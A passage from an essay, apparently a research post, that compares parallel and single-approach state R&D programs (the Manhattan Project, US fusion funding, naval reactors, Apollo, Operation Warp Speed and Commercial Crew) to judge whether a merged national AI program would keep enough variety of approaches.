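| Mid-1944 | British scientists | Give up on gaseous diffusion |

If the program had pursued only one method, its choice would have depended on the month in which it decided. Most of the choices would probably have been too slow. The gaseous diffusion plant started production only in January 1945, the centrifuge didn't work during the war at all, and the electromagnetic plant worked, but late and badly. The judges never ranked plutonium alone first, although it turned out to be by far the cheapest way to make a bomb. Conant was particularly doubtful about it, and was "boggled" by the idea of planning a program around an element that nobody had produced in visible quantities.

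A program that pursued only one route would have had more money and engineers for it, so it might have finished that route sooner than the real project did. But the engineers were often waiting for an answer to a physical or chemical problem, and more money did little to produce those answers faster.

### What Groves dropped and what he built

The Army took over the project slowly. The first commander put off buying a production site in Tennessee and couldn't get a high enough priority for scarce materials. Groves replaced him in September 1942 and settled both matters within two days. In October he told the Chicago scientists to choose a reactor design within a week, because even a wrong decision was better than none. If no single design stood out, they were to pursue more than one. His rule was that "time was more important than money," so when he had to choose between a good method and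 a promising one, he built both.

The project did close one route, the centrifuge. The group at the University of Virginia needed rotors that could spin very fast without vibrating apart, and the parts of the model that Westinghouse built kept failing. A full plant might need tens of thousands of the machines. Conant called the centrifuge the "weakest horse" in October 1942, and the policy committee cancelled it on 12 November. According to Hershberg, its supporters kept trying to revive it for some time.

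The committee sent the other three straight to full size, although the plutonium route did get a pilot plant at Oak Ridge after all. All three were expensive:

- Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, took 25 percent of the whole budget, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.
- K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant on the same site, took 27 percent. Gosling gives its cost as $500 million, which puts Y-12 at about $460 million.
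- The plutonium reactors and chemical plants, mostly at Hanford in Washington state, cost roughly $370 million. This is an estimate from Ord's figures, which put isotope separation at about 60 percent of the budget and the uranium bomb at about three times the cost of the plutonium one.

The planners' estimate of $100 million per route was therefore too low by a factor of four or five. If Conant had known the actual costs, it would have been much harder to argue for pursuing every route at once.

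There was also plenty of parallel work inside each route, and much of it was cheap. In late 1942 the chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium plants, ranked four ways to cool the reactors and put ordinary water last. Three months later it chose water, because physicists had found that the chain reaction had more neutrons to spare than expected, and because DuPont's engineers had begun to doubt their favourite, helium. Chemists at Chicago studied a dozen ways to extract plutonium. They gave priority to one that used lanthanum fluoride, then switched to bismuth phosphate. When bismuth phosphate failed at a later step in a pilot plant, they used lanthanum fluoride for that step and a third method, with peroxide, for the final purification.

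### The crisis of 1944

Because Groves had skipped the pilot plants for uranium, he discovered the faults at full scale. In late 1943 the tanks at Y-12 leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnet coils. Groves shut down the first unit on 15 December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. By the end of February 1944 the second unit had made about 200 grams of uranium containing only 12 percent uranium-235, and a bomb needed many kilograms of uranium-235. At K-25, nobody had yet made a good enough barrier.

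Work on plutonium seemed to be going better until July. The bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, directed by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had put most of its effort into a "gun" that would fire one piece of plutonium into another at about 3,000 feet per second. Each piece is below the critical mass, but together they exceed it. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before the pieces have fully met, the bomb blows itself apart with little force. Some heavy nuclei split on their own and release neutrons, which is called spontaneous fission. The laboratory had measured the rate of spontaneous fission in tiny plutonium samples from a particle accelerator and thought a fast gun could bring the pieces together in time.

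The first plutonium from a reactor arrived in April 1944, and it split spontaneously at five times the rate of earlier samples. Plutonium that stays in a reactor absorbs extra neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, which often splits on its own and releases stray neutrons. Because these neutrons come at random, a gun with a chance p of working at the old rate would have a chance of about p⁵ at the new one, so a 70 percent chance would fall to 17 percent. Tests continued until July and gave the same result.

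According to Lenfle, the project now had plutonium but no bomb design that could use it. The gun design would still work with uranium-235, but the plants had made very little of it.

### How the backups took over

The laboratory had kept implosion as a backup. In this method, explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from all sides until it exceeds the critical mass, much faster than a gun can join two pieces. Oppenheimer had assigned a small group to implosion in 1943, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer ran its early tests in relative obscurity. Late that year the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a faster, more even squeeze would need less plutonium, and that the plutonium could be less pure. Oppenheimer then gave the work more support.

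In July 1944 Oppenheimer reorganised Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks. He told Groves that the measurements ruling out the plutonium gun were new and might be wrong, and that for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to the gun without losing more than a month. Keeping a dropped approach recoverable for a while would be a good habit in AI research too, because a disappointing test may only mean that somebody made a mistake.

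Implosion was a much harder problem than the gun. There was no theory of it, and the first experimenters just set off explosives to see what happened, according to Gillier and Lenfle's *Experimenting in the Unknown*. The explosives had to squeeze the plutonium almost perfectly symmetrically. The laboratory settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, a little over a year after the crisis began. If Oppenheimer had begun work on implosion only when the gun failed, he would have had neither the early experiments nor von Neumann's suggestion. A plutonium bomb would probably have come too late for the war, although the early group was so small that the delay might have been only a few months.

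The project's uranium work got help from outside. The physicist Philip Abelson had been working on thermal diffusion since 1940. The government's uranium committee considered the method that year, and Bush and Conant decided in 1942 that it would take too long. By then Abelson had moved to the Navy, which was interested in nuclear power for submarines and paid for the work itself. Roosevelt had told the bomb's planners to keep the Navy out of their deliberations, and Groves wasn't up to date on Abelson's work when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in spring 1944.

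Oppenheimer suggested that although thermal diffusion couldn't enrich uranium far enough for a bomb, its slightly enriched product might serve as raw material for Y-12. Groves sent a team to see Abelson's 100-column plant and gave a contractor 90 days from late September to build a 2,142-column plant at Oak Ridge. The new plant, which he called S-50, ran on steam from K-25's nearly complete power station. By February 1945 the production committee at Oak Ridge had found that it was best to enrich uranium first in S-50, then in K-25, then in Y-12, and in April K-25 proved able to perform its stage.

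The chain worked so well because Y-12's machines could process only so many uranium atoms an hour, whatever the mixture, so the amount of uranium-235 they collected rose roughly in proportion to its share in the feed. Raising that share from 0.7 to 1.4 percent would about double Y-12's output, and raising it to 7 percent would multiply it by ten. Different methods also suited different stages. The early stages handle huge quantities of material, so equipment size and power use matter most. The later stages handle much less, so it matters more that the machines are easy to run and don't hold uranium up for long. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of the project, concluded that a plant combining two or more processes might be best.

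### Combining approaches as well as racing them

Lenfle argues that the most useful things the Manhattan Project did were to move people from one approach to another, add an approach it had earlier rejected, and combine methods that had been competitors. He says these are missing from the account most economists since Nelson had given of parallel approaches, in which a project starts several, learns which is best, and drops the others. He divides the story into pure competition between approaches until mid-1944, then a period of switching, adding and combining, and a final push from February 1945 to finish the weapons.

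The change was probably less sudden than that. Gosling shows that Groves had already decided in late summer 1943 to use K-25 to feed Y-12, after Los Alamos warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as expected. The chemists at Hanford combined their methods too. But Lenfle's main finding holds. Because Groves had several methods, he could use each for the step it did best, which he couldn't have done if he had funded only one.

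At Oak Ridge, the second and third approaches improved the first, so they had some value even when nothing else failed. This benefit is missing from the arithmetic of parallel work, in which a second approach helps only if the first turns out badly.

Lenfle says the enrichment methods could be combined because each took in uranium and put out uranium with a bit more uranium-235, so nobody had to redesign one plant to suit another. When two approaches can't be connected this simply, a manager can only choose one or finish both, as Groves did with the uranium and plutonium bombs.

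Some AI research also lets teams combine the results of different approaches. Text that one model writes can train a different model, and reinforcement learning tasks work with almost any network. Hassabis's hope of adding planning or memory to large language models also depends on combining approaches. Completely new network designs are harder to combine, because a lab can't easily join half of one trained network to half of another. So a merged program would gain most from combining its teams' data, tasks and tools, and less from bringing together rival network designs.

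Combining the processes also required someone with authority over all the plants. Groves could send one plant's product to another as raw material without negotiating a price. He also borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Y-12, because copper was scarce. Rival companies would have needed a contract for every transfer between plants, and each would have worried about helping a competitor.

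### How much came from outside

The Manhattan Project was a single program, yet it kept several routes open despite heavy pressure to pick one. It even funded a small group, led by the physicist Edward Teller, to work on the hydrogen bomb, though Oppenheimer knew it couldn't be ready during the war. This case is evidence against the claim that a single director will inevitably end long-shot projects.

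They can reply that the project inherited much of its variety. Before the Army arrived, Columbia University was working on gaseous diffusion, Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, Chicago on plutonium and Virginia on the centrifuge, and each approach had a well-known scientist to argue for it. Gosling describes keen competition among these groups in the autumn of 1942. Bush and Groves mostly had to keep existing approaches open, which is easier than inventing new ones. A merged AI program would likewise start with the variety of the labs it took over, but it might struggle to replace that variety.

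Thermal diffusion is the clearest evidence against relying on one authority. The project's own experts considered it and set it aside, and it survived because the Navy had a different purpose and its own budget. The two programs weren't completely separate, since Bush encouraged the Navy to support Abelson more generously in January 1943. But if Groves had controlled all nuclear research, he might well have shut down Abelson's work in 1942 or 1943, because he was hard on any research that didn't directly serve the bomb. The AI equivalent would be a funder who keeps funding a neglected method because they want something other than a general-purpose model, such as a robot or a tool for chemists.

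An even more important contribution came from Britain. Ord writes that the American program went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons, the kind that works, until the British explained it. The MAUD Committee's report of July 1941 also gave a specific plan and a critical mass of about ten kilograms. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, though Bush and Conant had a draft from their London office. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. So the Americans learned how a uranium bomb could work from a separate group with a different view of the problem. The British group was wrong about plutonium, however, and the Americans benefited from ignoring its view on that.

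Having several national programs didn't prevent the centrifuge from being abandoned in the 1940s. The American, British and Soviet programs all ran into trouble with it and switched to other methods. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work with fairly minor changes, and it became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks that the American and Soviet programs both settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. Rival AI labs with correlated bets might make the same mistake as each other in a similar way.

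Several small programs also failed to match one large one. Ord notes that all five major powers in the war tried to build a bomb, and only the United States succeeded before it ended. Britain was ahead on theory but couldn't afford the factories while fighting for its survival. Japan had about 100 researchers on the problem, and the Soviet program had about 20 scientists in 1943. The United States succeeded after increasing its spending from about $15 million in the three years before its big commitment to $1.8 billion in the three years after. The other countries could supply ideas, but they couldn't build a plant the size of K-25.

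Finally, the project didn't share results as freely as the case for merging assumes. Groves told people only what they needed for their own work. Conant told Groueff that he and Richard Tolman were the only scientists who could visit every site, and that the others mostly stayed with their own projects. Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where staff could hear about everything. Between sites, though, the benefit of a single program depended on a few people at the top noticing which results fitted together, and they nearly overlooked Abelson's work.

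### Did the extra routes make the bomb come sooner?

Ord calculates that the project finished its first uranium and plutonium bombs within three days of each other. Either route alone would therefore have given the United States a bomb in the summer of 1945, and pursuing both sped up the first one by at most three days. A sceptic could also argue that K-25 was a $500 million gamble that came too late to matter much, because Y-12 had been the main hope since 1942 and was already producing material.

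This objection is right about what happened, but it relies on information that nobody had at the time. In July 1944 both routes were in serious trouble, and either could have failed. If each had a 50 percent chance of producing a bomb by August 1945, and their problems were independent, pursuing both would have raised the chance of success to 75 percent. The plutonium route cost about a third as much as the uranium one, so it would have been good value for a president who thought the outcome of the war might depend on the bomb. The routes weren't fully independent, since both relied on Los Alamos and competed for the same workers and materials, so the true gain was probably smaller. The plutonium route also produced more bombs, and the military thought one bomb would not be enough to win the war.

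K-25's value is harder to judge. Lenfle thinks that feeding Y-12 with partly enriched uranium very probably saved the uranium bomb, and output rises with the quality of the feed, which supports his view. But the diffusion plants fed Y-12 for only about half a year before Hiroshima. The evidence doesn't show whether Groves would have done nearly as well by putting K-25's money into more electromagnetic units, as the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence kept urging, or would have had more units that broke down in the same way. S-50 was better value because it copied a working plant and used steam that was already available.

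The project also finished late. The May 1942 committee had predicted six bombs by July 1944, but the first was ready a year later, after Germany, the reason for the scientists' hurry, had surrendered. Pursuing several approaches at once raised the chance of having a bomb by 1945, but it didn't make the committee's optimistic date achievable. Every approach required the same slow steps of building factories, making the first grams of material and learning how it behaved.

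### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The physicists knew what they were trying to build and were mostly uncertain about how to build it. By the end of 1942 they had produced a chain reaction, and they knew from theory that enough uranium-235 would explode if they could bring it together fast enough. They were so sure the gun-type uranium bomb would work that the Army dropped it on Hiroshima without first testing a complete one. AI experts disagree about whether present methods can reach the goal at all, so every approach a director pursues might prove insufficient. This makes variety more valuable than it was to Groves, but also harder to choose, because nobody can be confident that a list of approaches includes the right one. Implosion, which began with no theory, is the part of the project that most resembles AI research.

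The bomb project also had a clear endpoint. Engineers could measure grams of uranium per day and neutrons per second, and a fivefold rise in spontaneous fission settled the argument about the plutonium gun. Small-scale tests of a new neural network rarely give such clear results, so an AI director would find it harder to decide when to close a team or give it more time.

In 1942 there was no nuclear industry to merge. Groves hired companies such as DuPont, Westinghouse and Tennessee Eastman for their engineering. DuPont took a fee of one dollar and gave its patents to the government. An AI program would have to merge working companies first, and Wentworth argued that it couldn't count on the speed-up the Manhattan Project got from putting money into a neglected field.

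Cost was less of a constraint for Groves than it would be for an AI program. Relative to national income, the project at its peak cost about a fifth of what America's biggest technology companies expect to spend this year, and that was enough to build every promising route at full scale. A government that tried to build both whenever two AI methods looked good would soon spend far more than the Manhattan Project ever did.

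Conant thought the main limit was priority, and that Groves could never have built the plants without the right to take workers and materials from projects that other commanders badly wanted for the war. Advanced chips are a similar limit in AI, because a national program could get enough of them quickly only by taking them from somebody else. Groves could replace the copper he lacked with silver from the Treasury, but the government has no comparable reserve of chips.

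The Manhattan Project pursued several approaches at once, but not all state projects do. *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2014) compares it with Polaris, the Navy's submarine missile program, and finds that the managers of Polaris concentrated on controlling the design process, while those of the Manhattan Project explored different solutions at the same time. The Army was willing to pay for four or five approaches to the same problem because it was afraid, did not know which would work, and had nearly unlimited funds.

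## State programs that settled on one approach

Groves rarely had to drop a route for lack of money, but most state programs do, and critics of a merged AI program often have such a program in mind. Wentworth's example was nuclear fusion. He thought researchers had been learning quickly in the 1960s until one faction won the funding and progress became very slow.

### Many designs and one good result

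Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, and releases energy. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of loose nuclei and electrons that no solid container can hold, so most designs hold it with magnets. The US government began paying for this work in 1951, and during the 1950s researchers tried several magnetic designs. A pinch squeezes the plasma with an electric current. A mirror is a straight tube whose magnetic field is stronger at the ends, which turns particles back. A stellarator is a ring surrounded by twisted coils. The plasma became unstable in all of these designs.

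Despite the variety, progress was very slow in the 1960s, and government and private interest was fading by the second half of the decade, according to *The Fusion Energy Program* (1995), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress.

The tokamak, the design that revived the field, came from outside the American program. Soviet physicists had been building tokamaks since the mid-1950s. A tokamak is also a ring, but a current through the plasma supplies part of the magnetic field, so the coils can be simpler. In 1968 a Moscow team reported that its T-3 machine had reached 10 million degrees and kept its heat for more than 10 milliseconds, about ten times better than any rival. The claim was hard to believe, so the Soviet director invited British physicists to check it, according to *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, published by the international tokamak project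 ITER. They brought five tonnes of equipment, fired a laser into 88 bursts of plasma and confirmed the temperature in August 1969.

Princeton decided at once to turn its large stellarator into a tokamak. The conversion took six months, according to the physicist Meade (2009), who writes that sceptics became advocates "overnight". The rebuilt machine soon matched the Soviet results. This decision is hard to fault, since it followed an independent measurement and a successful repetition. But the Soviet tokamak, T-3, had been running for about nine years by then, and it had survived because a different government was paying for it.

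### When the money fell

After the tokamak arrived, the American fusion program explored more alternative designs than before, as its funding grew from $34 million in 1970 to over $350 million in 1979. In 1974 a committee approved the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton. According to Physics Today, the committee consisted of the program's head, Robert Hirsch, his three deputies and the fusion directors of the four main laboratories. One member, Kenneth Fowler of Livermore, the leading mirror laboratory, had been sceptical but endorsed the plan. Two years later Livermore began its own large machine, the Mirror Fusion Test Facility, to compete with the tokamak. Outside reviewers in 1978 approved of this "two-horse race" and wanted to let other designs join if they earned it.

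The budget peaked in real terms in 1977 and had fallen by half by 1988. Physics Today reported at the time that a cut in 1984 delayed both big machines and threatened to close the Elmo Bumpy Torus at Oak Ridge, once the best-funded of the other alternatives. On 21 February 1986, about 300 people gathered at Livermore to celebrate the completion of the mirror machine. The Department of Energy shut it down the same day, and nobody ever turned it on, according to Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*.

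The department had decided that it couldn't afford to run both this machine and TFTR. Smaller mirrors had already given disappointing results, and running the big one would have cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Still, the department had spent $372 million without getting evidence for or against the design. The costs in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Alternate Concepts for Fusion Energy* show that smaller projects fared little better.

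| Design | Machine | Cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Mirror Fusion Test Facility, Livermore | $372 million | Closed on completion, 1986 |
| Reversed field pinch | Unfinished machine, Los Alamos | $58 million | Cancelled during construction |
| Stellarator | Advanced Toroidal Facility, Oak Ridge | $19 million | Ran intermittently, mothballed 1994 |
| Field-reversed configuration | Large S Experiment, Washington state | $14 million | Lost its main funding a year after construction |

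The last of these is the hardest to defend. A field-reversed configuration is a plasma that generates much of the magnetic field confining it, which might allow a small, simple reactor. Early tests were encouraging, and the experiments would have cost about $3 million a year, roughly 1 percent of the fusion budget. The department dropped them, then spent about a quarter of that amount studying whether the machine could help refuel tokamaks. The Soviet T-3 tokamak might have remained unknown if Moscow had funded it for only one year.

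The department admitted in its 1993 budget request that it had been forced to "prematurely narrow its focus to the tokamak concept". By 1995 two planned tokamaks and TFTR accounted for 88 percent of the $373 million it requested.

Congress could overrule the department, and some of the narrowing was a response to congressional pressure. In 1995, however, Congress appropriated 40 percent less than the department had requested and told it to do more work on alternatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. Scientific panels, which could only advise, had urged the same breadth in 1990 and 1992.

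Outsiders could continue if a government backed them. Japan was building a stellarator for about $1 billion, and Germany planned one of similar size. In the United States, the nuclear weapons program spent $176 million in 1995 on inertial fusion, which uses lasers or particle beams to crush a pellet of fuel, because the physics resembles that of a hydrogen bomb. The Navy had kept work on thermal diffusion going in much the same way.

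### Did the tokamak starve something better?

Wentworth suspects that much better designs exist and that nobody found them because the funding went to people who wanted ever larger tokamaks. Recent investment gives this some support. World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026) describes a survey of 56 private companies, of which 48 percent work on magnetic confinement, 21 percent on inertial fusion and 14 percent on a mixture. Of the four companies that raised the most in the year to July, only Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak, and it raised $863 million. Proxima Fusion is designing a stellarator, Helion Energy compresses field-reversed plasmas, and Inertia Enterprises uses lasers. These three raised $1.43 billion, 62 percent of the four companies' total. Investors could be wrong, and no company has yet built a fusion power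 plant.

The laser result is better evidence that the leading design, the tokamak, wasn't the only one worth funding. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, funded by the weapons program, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than the lasers had delivered to it. No tokamak had done this. At its best, the TFTR tokamak produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating. The Livermore result was still a long way from a power station, because the lasers drew far more electricity from the grid than the pellet released.

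Defenders of the tokamak reply that it won on results. American experiments increased their fusion power about 100-million-fold in the 20 years before 1995. Progress slowed later. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* finds little progress since 2000 on the triple product, the standard measure, which multiplies a plasma's density, temperature and confinement time. By then the next step was ITER, which planners in 1995 expected to cost around $10 billion and to start running in 2005. It is still unfinished. Researchers who wait decades for one enormous machine learn slowly, though a shortage of money explains the wait just as well as the choice of design does.

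Better magnets are the other half of the reply. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises as

power density ∝ B⁴,

where B is the strength of the magnetic field. Doubling the field gives 16 times the power, so a much smaller tokamak can do the same work. Commonwealth's chief executive, Mumgaard (2025), told Congress that a successful test of a powerful magnet made from newer superconductors came first, and helped the company raise $1.8 billion. Only then did it start building SPARC, its demonstration tokamak. For this design, materials do seem to have been the main limit. They explain less about Helion or the laser companies, which depend on other advances.

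A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly argues more sharply against the alternatives, claiming that American stellarators built after the tokamak's success had "at best lackluster results". But the Oak Ridge stellarator ran only intermittently before the department retired it, for budget reasons rather than performance. There was good evidence for the move to tokamaks in 1969, but the closures between 1986 and 1992 were mostly due to a shortage of money. The field certainly lost knowledge through those closures, but it is still unknown whether it also lost a better reactor.

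### The Navy's reactor

Civil nuclear power narrowed for a different reason. Its first big customer, the US Navy, wanted reactors for submarines, not cheap electricity. A fission reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and usually a moderator to slow the neutrons, and light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Around 1950 the Navy's program under Captain Hyman Rickover chose this type for its first nuclear submarine. It was compact, and the water also shielded the crew from radiation. As a hedge, Rickover put a sodium-cooled reactor in the second submarine, but he replaced it with a water-cooled one after trouble with leaks.

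The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear program, then gave Rickover's team the job of building the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. It opened in 1957 with a reactor based on naval designs. According to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, companies scaled up the design for their own plants, and in 1964 Milton Shaw, whose reputation had grown with Shippingport, became the commission's director of reactor development. Government money mattered a great deal. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) estimates that the commission accounted for about 20 percent of all federal research spending just after the war, and that power reactors took about 40 percent of its research budget on average.

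The economist Robin Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, treats this history as a case of lock-in. When a technology improves with use, an early lead can make it dominant even if a rival would have been better with as much use. He says light water reactors are widely considered inferior and argues that they owe their position largely to the Navy's early investment.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10 percent each time the number built doubles. After five doublings, the leading design costs 59 percent (0.9⁵) of what it did at first. A rival that would be 30 percent cheaper at equal experience starts at 70 percent of that original cost. A utility comparing the two today will sensibly buy the worse design, and each purchase increases that design's lead.

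Cowan's claim that light water was inferior is the weak point of his argument. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors the basis of the world's nuclear power. France made its last export sale of one, to Spain, in 1967. By the end of 1975 light water dominated the world market, and Canada's heavy-water design was the only possible competitor left (Atomic Insights, *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*). So other countries were able to keep developing rival designs with the backing of rich governments, and most of those designs still lost. Cowan could answer that they were competing with a design whose early costs the US Navy had already paid.

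A review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reported in Scientific American, found that sodium-cooled reactors such as TerraPower's Natrium would probably use uranium less efficiently than light-water reactors, and that their coolant can burn in air or water. But nobody has run a rival to the light-water reactor in hundreds of power stations for 60 years, so newer comparisons like this one can't show which type would be better given equal experience.

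The commission's own choice of reactor turned out worse than the Navy's. Under Shaw it put most of its money for new designs into the sodium-cooled breeder, a reactor meant to make more fuel than it burned. In 1973 it told Oak Ridge to stop developing a molten-salt reactor, although a small one had worked there in the 1960s. Congress cancelled the main breeder project in 1983. The commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw them could have overruled Shaw, but few others in the country had the money or the licences to build an experimental reactor.

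The Navy's choice worked well for speed, leading to a civilian power station within about seven years. Any harm it did came decades later. A merged AI program that mainly served the military might make a similar tradeoff, with a high P(t) for the abilities the military wanted and less work on methods useful elsewhere.

### Apollo's flight plan

NASA settled on one approach and succeeded. In 1961 it was considering three ways to land people on the Moon and bring them home. It could launch one huge new rocket straight there, assemble a ship in Earth orbit from two launches, or leave the main ship in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back. The last plan, lunar-orbit rendezvous, frightened many engineers because the crew would die if the lander failed to meet the ship.

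Its advantage was weight. A rocket's fuel needs grow exponentially with the change of speed it has to make:

starting mass / final mass = e^(Δv / vₑ),

where Δv is the change of speed and vₑ is the speed of the exhaust. Landing from lunar orbit takes about 2.1 kilometres per second and returning about 1.9, and the lander's exhaust left at about 3.05. The ratio is therefore about 3.7, so every kilogram that makes the round trip to the surface needs another 2.7 kilograms of fuel, without counting bigger tanks and engines. Leaving the crew's 5.8-tonne capsule in orbit saved nearly 16 tonnes, when the Saturn V could send only about 45 tonnes to the Moon.

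John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, had argued for this plan for months with little success. In November 1961 he went over his superiors' heads and wrote to the agency's associate administrator, Robert Seamans. The centre in Houston that would build the spacecraft was the first to accept the plan. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama favoured assembly in Earth orbit until June 1962, when von Braun told his surprised staff that lunar-orbit rendezvous offered the best chance of a landing within the decade. NASA announced the decision in July. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued against it with NASA's leaders in front of the president that September, but Kennedy let the choice stand.

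No company or university could have continued with a different plan by itself. That mattered less here because the engineers could compare the plans on paper. They knew the laws of motion exactly and the weights fairly well, and their main doubt was whether two spacecraft could meet in orbit. NASA tested this cheaply near Earth in the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966, before any Apollo crew depended on it. The Soviet Union, working separately, also chose lunar-orbit rendezvous.

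The Institute for Progress repeats a comparison that explains why the same method failed in fusion: building a fusion reactor is like what Apollo would have been if NASA had needed to work out Newton's laws while building the rockets. AI research is closer to fusion than to Apollo, because nobody can calculate whether a new network design will learn to plan.

### How a program narrows

In fusion, most of the expert panels wanted more variety than the program had, so the narrowing can't have been simply a matter of scientists backing their favourite. The budget did much of it. An early test of a new idea is cheap, but it is worth paying for only if somebody can afford the next stage. Suppose the test costs c and has a chance p of success, the next stage costs D, and a working design is worth G. The test is worth

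p × (G − D) − c.

With p at 10 percent, G at $1 billion, D at $200 million and c at $3 million, that comes to $77 million. If the flagship project has already taken the $200 million, the next stage will never happen and the test is worth minus $3 million. Fusion officials reasoned this way. A 1992 panel reported that researchers had come to believe they shouldn't propose non-tokamak designs, because there would be no money for the next, more expensive step even if a design succeeded. When the department finally offered $1.2 million a year for new concepts, it received 24 applications for three grants.

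This reasoning also distorts what a review committee sees. If researchers don't submit proposals they expect to be rejected, the committee has few alternatives to consider, and the field looks more united than it is.

The federal program paid to train most of America's plasma physicists, so its choice of machine shaped the skills a generation of them learned. After the mirror machine closed, Livermore's scientists joined tokamak experiments in San Diego and Princeton, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. Three years after the closure, engineers were reusing $11 million worth of the machine's magnets to test parts for ITER, as The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reported. Even without a ban, restarting mirror research would have meant finding new people as well as new money.

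A merged AI program would start under much less of this pressure. Fusion's three big tokamaks took 88 percent of the budget, while OpenAI's final training runs took less than a tenth of its research compute in 2024. AI experiments also run on the same chips, so closing one project, unlike closing a half-built reactor, frees its equipment for another. The pressure would rise if the government cut the program's budget, or if its largest training run grew until it left little for other work.

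Rival AI labs also have flagship projects, and their research chiefs make the same calculation about the next stage. But there are several chiefs, whereas American designers of mirror machines could ask only one department for funding.

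## State programs that paid for several approaches at once

Some governments have deliberately funded rivals, usually because they feared delay more than expense, as Conant did in 1942. Their programs are the best available test of whether one funder will keep several approaches going until there is enough evidence to choose between them. Two of these programs are ongoing contests among AI teams.

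### Six vaccines, three technologies

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop a COVID-19 vaccine within months instead of the usual ten years or more. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a study by the office that audits federal programs for Congress, found that to save time and limit risk, officials and companies overlapped trials that normally follow one another, began manufacturing before the results came in, and picked vaccines that provoke immunity in different ways. Officials considered four technologies and chose six candidates from three of them.

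| Technology | Candidates | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA: gives cells instructions for making a viral protein | Pfizer/BioNTech, Moderna | Both won emergency authorisation in December 2020 |
| Viral vector: a harmless virus carries the instructions | Janssen, AstraZeneca | Janssen won authorisation in February 2021; AstraZeneca never did, but sold widely abroad |
| Protein: injects the protein itself with an immune booster | Novavax, Sanofi/GSK | Novavax won authorisation in July 2022; Sanofi/GSK lost months to a weak dose and never did |

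The government was spending more than $10 billion on the six, according to HSToday, a security news site, or about $1.7 billion each. Spreading them over three technologies was worth a great deal, because vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. Suppose each technology has a 50 percent chance of working against the virus, and each company has a 50 percent chance of making a good vaccine from a technology that works. Six companies using one technology would produce at least one good vaccine with probability

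0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁶) = 49 percent,

while two companies on each of three technologies would do so with probability

1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.75)³ = 76 percent.

However, all six vaccines targeted the virus's spike protein, so they would probably all have failed if that had been the wrong choice.

With hindsight, the two mRNA vaccines would have been enough. They arrived a week apart, and the other four candidates added little in the first American winter. But no regulator had licensed an mRNA vaccine before 2020, so a cautious planner with one choice might well have picked the older protein technology, whose first American authorisation came 19 months after Pfizer's. Extra candidates were also cheap insurance. One that cost $1.7 billion and had a 10 percent chance of ending the emergency a month sooner was worth buying if that month was worth at least $17 billion, or about 1 percent of monthly American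 economic output.

Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed for the first vaccine to reach Americans, only a promise of $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if it worked. The German government gave its partner BioNTech up to €375 million. Warp Speed's managers also had an excellent test of whether a vaccine worked. In Pfizer's trial, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, against 8 in a vaccinated group of nearly the same size, an efficacy of 1 − 8/162, or 95 percent.

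### Two capsules for one job

NASA's Commercial Crew Program kept funding two companies, but their methods differed little. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, Americans could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft, at up to $90 million a seat, according to NASA's inspector general. By August 2013, NASA had spent $1.1 billion on developing American alternatives and was working with Boeing, SpaceX and Sierra Nevada. Boeing and SpaceX were designing capsules, while Sierra Nevada was designing a small winged spaceplane.

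In 2014 NASA dropped the spaceplane and signed fixed-price contracts with Boeing for $4.2 billion and SpaceX for $2.6 billion. GAO noted that both capsules were due to be ready for certification by 2017. NASA certified SpaceX's capsule in 2020, and SpaceX has since flown 12 crewed missions. Boeing's Starliner has had helium leaks, propulsion failures and parachute faults. It has carried a crew once, in June 2024, and NASA later put that flight in its most serious class of mishap. Starliner probably won't be certified before 2027, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

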